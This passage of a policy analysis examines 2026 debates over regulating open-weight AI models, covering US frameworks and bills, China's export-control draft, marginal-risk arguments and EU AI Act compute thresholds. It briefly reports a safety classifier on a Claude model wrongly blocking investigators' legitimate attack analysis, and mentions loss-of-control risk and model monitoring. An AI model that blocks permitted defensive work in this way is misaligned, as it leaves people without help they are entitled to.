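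The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, CBS News reports that the company's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on Claude models mistook their analysis for an attempted attack and blocked it.

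The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which implies that a later restriction could be timely, but the signatories don't say what would make one timely. They come closest when they ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Under that standard, restrictions would follow an injury instead of a test result. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so by then the best opportunity to prevent the injury would have passed. Meta and Mistral pledged in 2024 to set thresholds. The letter they signed two years later mentions none, though a short public letter neither replaces nor cancels a safety framework.

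Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

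He also disputed the claim that open access necessarily favors defenders. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defenses take years to deploy. He wanted testing to settle the question and thought there was nearly a consensus on testing. He was probably right, since the signatories had also praised rigorous evaluation, but agreeing to test models does not require agreeing on how to act on the results.

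Neither text covers what should happen to an open model that fails testing. If an American company planned to publish its weights and a test showed that the model could carry out serious attacks on its own, a signatory could argue for publishing it anyway and giving defenders a head start. Amodei could argue for keeping it closed until the developer found a better safeguard. Either position would be consistent with what its holder wrote in July. In June, Amodei had endorsed giving the government power to block unsafe models. Combined with mandatory testing, that power would amount to a ban on particular open models, but he did not mention it in his reply to the letter about bans.

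Fudan University's article interprets Amodei's testing proposal in commercial terms: Anthropic already pays for such tests, so a legal requirement would cost it little, while small developers and the open-source community would find it expensive. The exemption for less capable models addresses much of this objection, but not for open developers near the frontier.

### The framework leaves out open models

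The administration finished its voluntary review framework by the August 1 deadline but declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials went through the framework with companies on August 4. People familiar with the meetings told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework*, that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define either term. The framework also specified that nothing in it restricted open models after release.

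An open model can't be recalled after release, so 30 days of testing would be most valuable for the very models the exemption covered. The exemption probably did little immediate harm, because the strongest open models came from China and their developers were unlikely to volunteer for an American intelligence agency's tests.

The exemption soon looked temporary. On August 5, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told companies they might add open models later. She also reported that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, whose company is a leading American developer of open models, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. She doesn't claim that the meeting produced the exemption. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that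 officials were preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

The effect of that plan depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the best models available at the time, the threshold rises with every new closed model. An open model that matched June's closed models in November would still be five months behind the frontier, so it would never be covered. If "frontier" means a fixed score on the classified tests, the same open model would be covered in November. Outsiders can't tell which meaning officials intend.

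More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Stan (2026) cites a Semafor report in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. Most of the developers an expansion would affect had therefore not seen the rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the program works.

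### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced two bills on July 23 that would let the government act against a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to a July 2026 release from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from early June. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the bill's definitions in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) and explains its emergency powers in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A fourth bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would promote American open models and publicize the risks of foreign ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

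| Proposal | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An AI system that could cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security can order the company to take emergency action |
| FRONTIER Act | A written finding that a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce can suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use |
| Senate draft | A model that the government considers unsafe | The government can block it |
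| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | A model that comes from a foreign adversary | The government regularly announces its risks |

The FRONTIER Act uses a compute threshold to decide which models are covered and a judgment about danger to trigger emergency orders. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the secretary of commerce must rescind it once the developer meets those conditions. These requirements apply to the bill's own emergency orders, while the June letter to Anthropic rested on a separate power, export control.

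These protections make a long restriction hard to sustain. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary must make a new finding to renew a final order. Keeping a model restricted for a year would take a finding on day 45 and new ones on days 135, 225 and 315. If, for illustration, the secretary had a 90 percent chance of making each finding, the model would have about a 66 percent chance of staying restricted all year. Any single lapse would let the developer of an open model publish it.

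The AI Kill Switch Act would also require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. Developers can't do that to copies on other people's computers. Depending on how the final text treats published weights, the requirement could make it impossible to release a covered model openly, even if no provision mentions open models.

By mid-September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. Its co-author Jay Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. OpenAI backed the bill's independent audits that month (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent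 audits of AI models*). This agreement, like Amodei's consensus on testing, is about collecting evidence.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act moved forward in Congress on September 1. It sorts models by country of origin and, at least in published accounts, contains no danger test that an American open model could fail. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but a model's country of origin is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with it.

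### The House report and the accord

Two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April. When they questioned DoorDash in July, their chairmen acknowledged that firms had reasons to choose such models, including lower cost and greater customization (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The committees published their report, with 12 recommendations, on November 20.

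Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the committees' main recommendations. The government would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also wanted to go beyond an existing order, made public in October, that keeps DeepSeek out of civilian federal agencies. They did not propose a general ban on private use. They proposed a national program to produce competitive American open models, with public computing power and shared testing facilities, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

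The report contains good evidence about the models' use and weaker evidence about their danger. In the Lawfare article *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) notes that in August 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter directs requests to different AI models, so the figure leaves out firms that run a model on their own servers. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren finds the report vague on specific security risks. The committees warned that ordinary evaluations might miss problems, which he thinks is true of any AI system.

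The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, had offered a different bargain in October. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, it proposed protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, provided each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A model that failed would stay closed, a provision missing from both July texts. Openness advocates would also get a steady supply of models, whereas most threshold compromises give them only the right to publish weaker ones. The institute admits that the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

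The White House had meanwhile chosen to rely on companies' internal controls. On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026). On December 3 officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would monitor its models for unexpected access to other systems. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

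These commitments have dates and name who must act, so they are easier to check than the June order. They address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. None of the milestones concerns publishing weights, although Meta and Nvidia both develop open models.

### Stakes, lobbying and uncertainty

The deferred-conflict argument predicts that the parties will have more at stake as models approach a threshold. Commercial dependence on open models became substantial before Washington settled on a rule for them. That dependence may constrain policymakers less than the houses do in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. Cursor, a coding tool built partly on a Moonshot model, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. But SpaceX, which develops its own models, bought Cursor in August, so Cursor can probably give up Chinese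 models more easily than most customers.

Lobbying also became heavier and more public, but spending did not reliably predict the results. The newsletter Interconnects had expected closed companies' lobbying to produce stricter treatment of open models. The August framework instead treated them more leniently, even though three closed-model companies had commented on the draft. The November proposals are closer to the newsletter's forecast, since many of the Chinese models that American firms use are open. Business models did not reliably predict positions either. Axios had described OpenAI in July as warning policymakers about open models, but the company signed the letter defending them, though it also publishes some. Amodei opposed a ban that would have protected his company from competition. On July 28, Willison notes, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support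 an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development, which does not look like lobbying for their employers' profits.

Uncertainty best explains the argument. Experts disagreed about what Fable 5's jailbreak revealed and whether GLM-5.2 had caught up with Mythos, and the most favorable comparisons for Kimi K3 came from its developer. But some of the uncertainty was avoidable. Publishing the framework would have clarified what counts as a frontier model without revealing any test questions, but officials chose not to.

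The June order against Anthropic is the hardest case for the argument. If high stakes make governments hesitate, Commerce should have been slow to cut off a product that, by Anthropic's account, was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It acted within an evening, on evidence that Anthropic considered trivial. The stakes may have shortened the restriction, but they didn't prevent it. The Hugging Face attack is also hard to classify. A bill followed within days and talk of testing open models within weeks, as people who believe in waiting for evidence would hope, but by mid-September Congress hadn't passed any of the safety bills.

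Washington had never agreed on a threshold for open models, so nobody broke a promise about one. The events show how the dispute goes when nobody has settled the terms in advance, but they are weaker evidence about whether a precise agreement would have held.

The events of 2026 also don't show that restriction advocates would have kept an earlier victory. They won one with President Biden's 2023 executive order, but Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The mandatory 90-day review failed in May 2026, two months before Kimi K3 and the July letter. Both were executive actions, which a president can drop alone, so a statute might have lasted longer.

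## What if a developer outside the agreement crosses the threshold?

Even a statute binds only the developers under its jurisdiction. Chinese companies built most of the strong open-weight models of 2026, and Congress could not have stopped one of them from publishing a model as capable as one an American developer had agreed to hold back. The American developer could then reasonably question whether holding back still achieved anything.

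### How marginal risk can empty a threshold

The question turns on marginal risk. If R(A) is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year when the models in set A are available, the marginal risk of publishing another model m is

R(A plus m) − R(A).

Suppose the chance is 1 percent today, and the first open model that can coach a novice through making a weapon would raise it to 5 percent. Its marginal risk is four percentage points. A second model with the same ability might raise the chance only from 5 to 5.1 percent. An agreement that forbids any release adding more than one point would stop the first model and allow the second. So if an outsider publishes first, every signatory may publish too, and nobody has broken or amended the agreement. The restriction lapses when the danger is five times what it was. (The figures are invented.)

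A signatory that expects an outsider to publish soon can argue that its own release would come only a few months before the outsider's. The clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic relax their safeguards when a rival lacks them rest on similar reasoning.

The United States put a version of this into law. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes a Commerce Department rule of January 2025 that required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as any closed model trained with fewer operations than the published model that used the most. If anyone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt, including models that were more capable because their developers had trained them better. Commerce believed no existing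 model met the rule's criteria, so nobody learned how the exemption would work in practice. The department later said it would not enforce the rule.

Counting only marginal risk has a sensible purpose, because if an equivalent model is already free to download, keeping another one closed protects few people and deprives users of open access to it. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models.

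Two models can have the same ability but carry different risks. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A later model that did the same work on one good workstation would reach people who could not use the first, so its marginal risk could be larger even though it was no more capable. A developer claiming that its model adds nothing should therefore have to compare who could use each model, as well as what each can do.

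### Four months, or seven

How soon an outsider might catch up depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, puts the gap at about four months for general ability, which it measures with an index that pools scores from many tests. The UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, but only for hacking tasks. Neither figure measures how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so there is no published estimate of this gap for a threshold like Karnofsky's.

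American government evaluators estimated somewhat longer gaps. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, they judged DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the best models in May 2026. In July they found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which they dated to about six months earlier. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, so counting from release to release gives about four months, a large difference for so short a gap.

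Suppose a closed model crosses an agreed threshold on January 1, and officials only then start writing a rule for open models. The schedule of official steps below is invented, except for the 60-day comment period, which American agencies often allow.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Closed model crosses the threshold | January 1 |
| Evaluators agree that it has | February 1 |
| Officials propose a rule for open models | April 1 |
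| Open equivalent arrives, if the lag is four months | May 1 |
| Public comment ends | May 31 |
| Rule takes effect | July 1 |
| Open equivalent arrives, if the lag is seven months | August 1 |

With a four-month lag, the open model arrives two months before the rule, and with a seven-month lag it arrives one month after. If the parties had agreed on the consequence beforehand, the rule would have to wait only for the evaluators' month, leaving three months before the open model arrives on the shorter lag and six on the longer. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws that the closed model had found, but it is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

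The real margin could be wider, because developers finish closed models before releasing them, and testing during that period would detect a threshold crossing earlier. It could also be narrower, because a lag is an average over many tests, and an open model could match the frontier in one dangerous skill while trailing in the rest. Releasing a closed model may also help open developers catch up faster through distillation.

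### What Beijing has decided

Whether the outside developer publishes its weights is mostly up to Beijing. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 shows that officials did not consider those models an unacceptable risk.

On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster disagrees with the many people who took this as an endorsement of open weights whatever the danger. Xi went on to say that AI should be secure and controllable, and he closed by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. China's main regulation on generative AI likewise gives "equal emphasis" to development and security. In Schmitt's terms this is close to a dilatory formula,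 since it satisfies both demands without ranking them, but unlike in the American case, everyone knows who will do the ranking.

Openness has helped China by putting its models into products around the world, bringing its startups attention and investment, and undercutting expensive American rivals. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this openness, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to organize. He thinks hacking is a more likely reason, if open models begin to threaten Chinese interests, though a joint American and British assessment still rated the hacking abilities of top Chinese models well behind those of the leading models.

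Before Xi spoke, China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The most restrictive option was to bar public release. CNAS warns that without reliable tests some judgments will be wrong, and an open model that clears "a badly drawn line" spreads everywhere.

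On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology asked for comments on a proposal to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Exporting a model's weights or other core technology would require a license if the model met any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines.

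- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this level, and the largest used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, another word for weights. Four Chinese models since mid-2024 have passed this mark, Kimi K3 among them. A developer could avoid the test by stopping just short of it.
- It ranks in the global top ten. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and the measures include how often people use a model, so a popular but mediocre model could qualify.

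None of these tests measures danger. The consequences for open models are also mild. The ministry promised "automatic licensing" for open-source releases, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that such exports could go ahead once registered. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

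A separate entry is closer to a capability threshold. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists technology that generates malicious code, adapts to evade detection and could attack critical infrastructure among the outright prohibitions. Automatic licenses are available only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use one here. The public-domain exemption does cover prohibited technologies, however, so a developer that published before the rule took effect would be exempt. It is also uncertain whether officials would apply the entry to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

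Analysts differ mainly over how much the automatic license will restrain anyone. In a later CNAS piece, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri suggests that Beijing may be moving away from its long embrace of open models. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, thinks the aim for now is to monitor releases. He points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licenses on technology. Automatic licenses for goods usually take ten working days. The ministry could later use the system to delay or block a release. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft similarly.

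Colville's reading fits the evidence better. A government that wanted to end open releases would not have written an exemption and a faster process for them, and Beijing already had the power to block them. The draft would give Beijing regular notice of what developers are about to publish, which Washington lacks. Exporters have had to register since October 16, but on December 3 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal.

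### Which export controls still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open models can work only at the right chokepoints. The best one is just before publication, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Washington's June letter to Anthropic treated a foreigner's use of a model on the company's own servers as an export. China's draft would instead require a license to transfer the weights themselves, though open releases would get one almost automatically. It would not restrict the kind of access covered by Washington's letter. Neither government has yet used export law to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous open model.

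The January 2025 rule extended American jurisdiction to weights that a foreign company trained on certain American-controlled chips. Since the rule exempted published weights, a Chinese developer could escape it by publishing the weights. An American license requirement for publication would also face a free-speech obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

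Controls on computing power avoid the problem because they act on the next model. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting chips remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers would need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a China-based company access to more than a set amount of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the same rule formally rescinds the 2025 controls, including those on weights. The remaining American policy is therefore to slow Chinese developers down. That could lengthen the lag, but it may also encourage them to publish their weights. Webster notes that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve customers while training new models, and a company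 that gives its weights away lets other people supply the hardware.

The government can also act on American customers. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, officials have considered measures such as making companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches, or putting developers on the Entity List, which would cut off unlicensed dealings with them. These measures could keep a Chinese model out of a bank or a power company but, as Amodei argued about a ban, would not stop attackers from using it.

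### Agreements between governments

Amodei's July proposal for mandatory testing was conditional on the testing being global. Foreign evaluators can test a Chinese model without China's cooperation once it has been published, as American and British officials did in 2026. They need that cooperation to test a model before release, when a bad result could still prevent it. Washington and Beijing would also have to accept the same result, but so far Washington has kept its threshold secret, and Beijing's draft is based mostly on size and rank.

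A more ambitious idea is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which a nonprofit proposed in late 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would decide when that had happened. Existing and specialized models would be unaffected, and a developer could continue training a more general system if it showed a regulator that the annual risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent.

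The treaty is an if-then commitment between states, and it improves on most company promises by stopping a model before any weights exist. But it was written for loss of control, so a model that helped a terrorist might never trigger it. The risk limit amounts to one chance in 50,000 a year, and today's tests can't measure risk nearly that precisely, so a strict regulator would stop nearly every model and a lenient one would have to guess. The proposal also has no procedure for a disagreement between the American and Chinese institutes, which is when the treaty would matter most.

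Limits on training would also be hard to verify, because each government would have to know what the other was training. A ban on publishing weights would be much easier to monitor because publication is visible, but governments would first have proof of a violation when the weights were already public.

Governments also need a reason to believe each other. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their paper is about preventing war and doesn't discuss open weights, but the two main difficulties they identify apply to any promise about future models. The gain from breaking the promise may outgrow the penalty, as in the earlier $2 billion example, and the officials who made the promise may be replaced or change their minds. They conclude that reassurance would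 be difficult if rivals were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty, when modest steps might be enough.

Their paper also considers steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a country to go back on its word. Publishing weights is such a step in a narrow sense, because a country that has published its best model can no longer deny it to anyone. Restricting open models removes that reassurance. If the strongest models were all closed and mostly American, other countries would depend on a supplier that had already cut off every foreign user once, in June. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. A Chinese government asked to close its own models would want a guarantee of access to the alternatives, and after June an American promise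 of access would be hard to believe.

### How much a partial agreement can do

An agreement is easier to reach if few parties have to join. Suppose five developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back for a year. The chance that all five hold back is about 33 percent. If the decision instead rests with two governments, each with an independent 80 percent chance of restraining its own companies, the chance that both succeed is 64 percent. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Chinese labs supplied practically all the up-to-date open language models in July 2026, so the two-government case is closer to the present situation than the number of developers suggests. That would change if capable developers spread to more countries.

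Without China, American limits can affect when a dangerous open model appears but probably not whether one does. If an American company would otherwise have published at the frontier, a restriction delays the first open equivalent by roughly the lag, four to seven months on current estimates. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States must not regulate AI because China won't, and the October draft gives its argument some support, since China has at least proposed controls of its own. The delay is worth having if defenders use it, but it occurs only if the developers who accept the limits reach the threshold before anyone outside the agreement does.

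## Have the thresholds written into AI law held?

Between 2024 and 2026, presidents, governors and legislators withdrew or softened most of the rules that tied new duties to a level of training computation or to a date, often before any publicly known model had reached the level. A law should still be harder to loosen than a company's promise, because the company can't rewrite it alone.

| Rule | What changed | Who changed it | Had a model reached the threshold by then? |
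|---|---|---|---|
| EU "systemic risk" rules, 10²⁵ operations | Nothing so far | Nobody | Yes, many |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, due August 2, 2026 | The date | European Parliament and Council | Not applicable, but the date was six days away |
| President Biden's reporting rule, 10²⁶ operations | The whole rule | President Trump | None publicly known |
| US export rule on model weights, 10²⁶ operations | The whole rule | Commerce Department | No, in Commerce's view when it wrote the rule |
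| California's SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | The whole bill | Governor Newsom | None publicly known |
| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations | Nothing so far | Nobody | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, 10²⁶ operations | The consequence | Governor Hochul and the legislature | Yes, but the law wasn't yet in effect |

### Europe's line at 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to write technical documentation, explain each model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that a provider who publishes a model under an open license can skip some of the documentation, on certain conditions, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

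The exemption ends when a model counts as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must then test the model, including by staging attacks on it, reduce the risks this reveals, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyber threats. The last duty fits open-weight models badly because protecting weights from theft serves little purpose when anyone can download them.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out the test for systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. This is a capability threshold that uses computation as evidence. The Commission can also designate a small model that turns out to be dangerous, which a pure compute threshold would miss.

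According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's guidelines with an earlier working paper, the provider carries the burden of rebutting the presumption and may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 also placed the burden of proof on the provider.

The Act requires much less of a provider above the threshold than Karnofsky's example did. A developer may publish a model's weights if it tests the model and reduces the risks to the Commission's satisfaction. The law doesn't specify which test result would rule out a release, so the Commission has to make the most contested decision case by case.

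### Pressure to raise the number

Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts on its own under powers granted by the legislature. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates the checks on this power. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, has three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the power. A change could therefore take effect six months after the Commission adopts it, which is about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

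Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. He has long warned about catastrophic risk, so support for updating the threshold isn't always a sign of lobbying.

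The Commission had still not committed itself in April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from that February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. If officials raise the threshold without improving the criteria, they will have a weaker basis for designating the models that drop below it.

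Raising the European threshold would matter a great deal for open models. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it published in July 2024, and ChinaTalk cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for the largest released Chinese model. Both models are above the current threshold and would fall below it if the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, the figure in several American rules. The Commission could still designate either model, but it would have to make the case itself, whereas today the provider has to show that its model is harmless.

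Openness advocates can fairly reply that a threshold catching hundreds of ordinary models would use up the regulator's time as well as the developers' money. UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* reports that Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel expects hundreds of models to pass 10²⁵ within a few years and doesn't know how officials will supervise them all. He adds that some leading European startups already train their models in the United States, partly to avoid the uncertainty.

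### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them, including by fines, followed a year later. On August 29, 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked recipients, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks. Arab 48 reports that the Commission contacted some Chinese companies.

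The Commission hasn't named the recipients of its letters, so outsiders can't tell whether it has asked any open-weight developer about systemic risk. It hasn't announced a finding against any such developer. If Chinese open-weight developers did receive letters, the letters may well have concerned copyright and training data. The duties on those subjects apply below the threshold and are unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

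Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. An open model can therefore be well above the threshold for three years before the duties apply to it.

After an information request, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and order its provider to reduce the risk. In September 2026, when asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Withdrawing or recalling an open model would remove only the official copy.

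The Commission would do better to act before a model is published, but it is poorly placed to do so. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarizes a New York Times investigation that found that the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, and that the office enforcing it has only about 40 people in its safety unit. Early notification helps because it may alert officials to a coming model, but they would still need enough staff to examine it in time.

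### A deadline moved with six days left

The AI Act also has rules for systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Most of these rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The trigger was a date, so nobody could dispute whether it had occurred.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until technical standards and other support were available. Companies needed the standards to work out how to comply, but the standards were late. Legislators accepted a delay but set fixed dates of December 2, 2027, for most stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the AI changes from a wider package and rushed them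 through so that they would take effect before the original deadline. The changes entered into force on July 27, 2026.

The official reasons for the postponement are that the standards were late and that national authorities were appointed late. The late standards are a good reason, since a company can't easily meet a standard that doesn't exist. The late appointments are more troubling, because appointing those authorities was the governments' own job. Governments that had failed to do it voted in the Council to postpone the law that depended on it, so their own delay became a reason for the postponement.

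Postponing the rules also lets more products escape them, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Under the old timetable, a company that starts selling a hiring tool in March 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Under the new one, it can keep selling the same design after December 2027 without complying, unless public authorities are meant to use the tool, in which case the company has until August 2030 to comply.

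Critics who disagree about the Act are dissatisfied with the result. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing the problem. Mario Mariniello, also of Bruegel, told UDN that loosening the rules weakens the law without correcting its faults and won't help Europe catch up with the United States.

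This is the nearest European match to the deferred-conflict argument. Legislators agreed on the duties and the date, then reopened the agreement as the date approached. But they left the rules for general-purpose models alone, and the Commission's powers over those models began on schedule. Companies had been able to consult a code of practice for such models since July 2025, so missing guidance was a weaker excuse for reopening those rules.

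The same amendments banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from December 2, 2026. The ban covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose ordinary design makes such output foreseeable. It doesn't cover systems that need "significant technical modification" to produce the images, which gives open-weight developers some protection when users retrain their models. According to the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, with open-source release as an example. Legislators could evidently write a specific rule with open models in mind once the harm was visible.

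### Washington's number and its monitoring plan

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. The order put no limit on publication, but it told NTIA to consult the public and advise on models with widely available weights.

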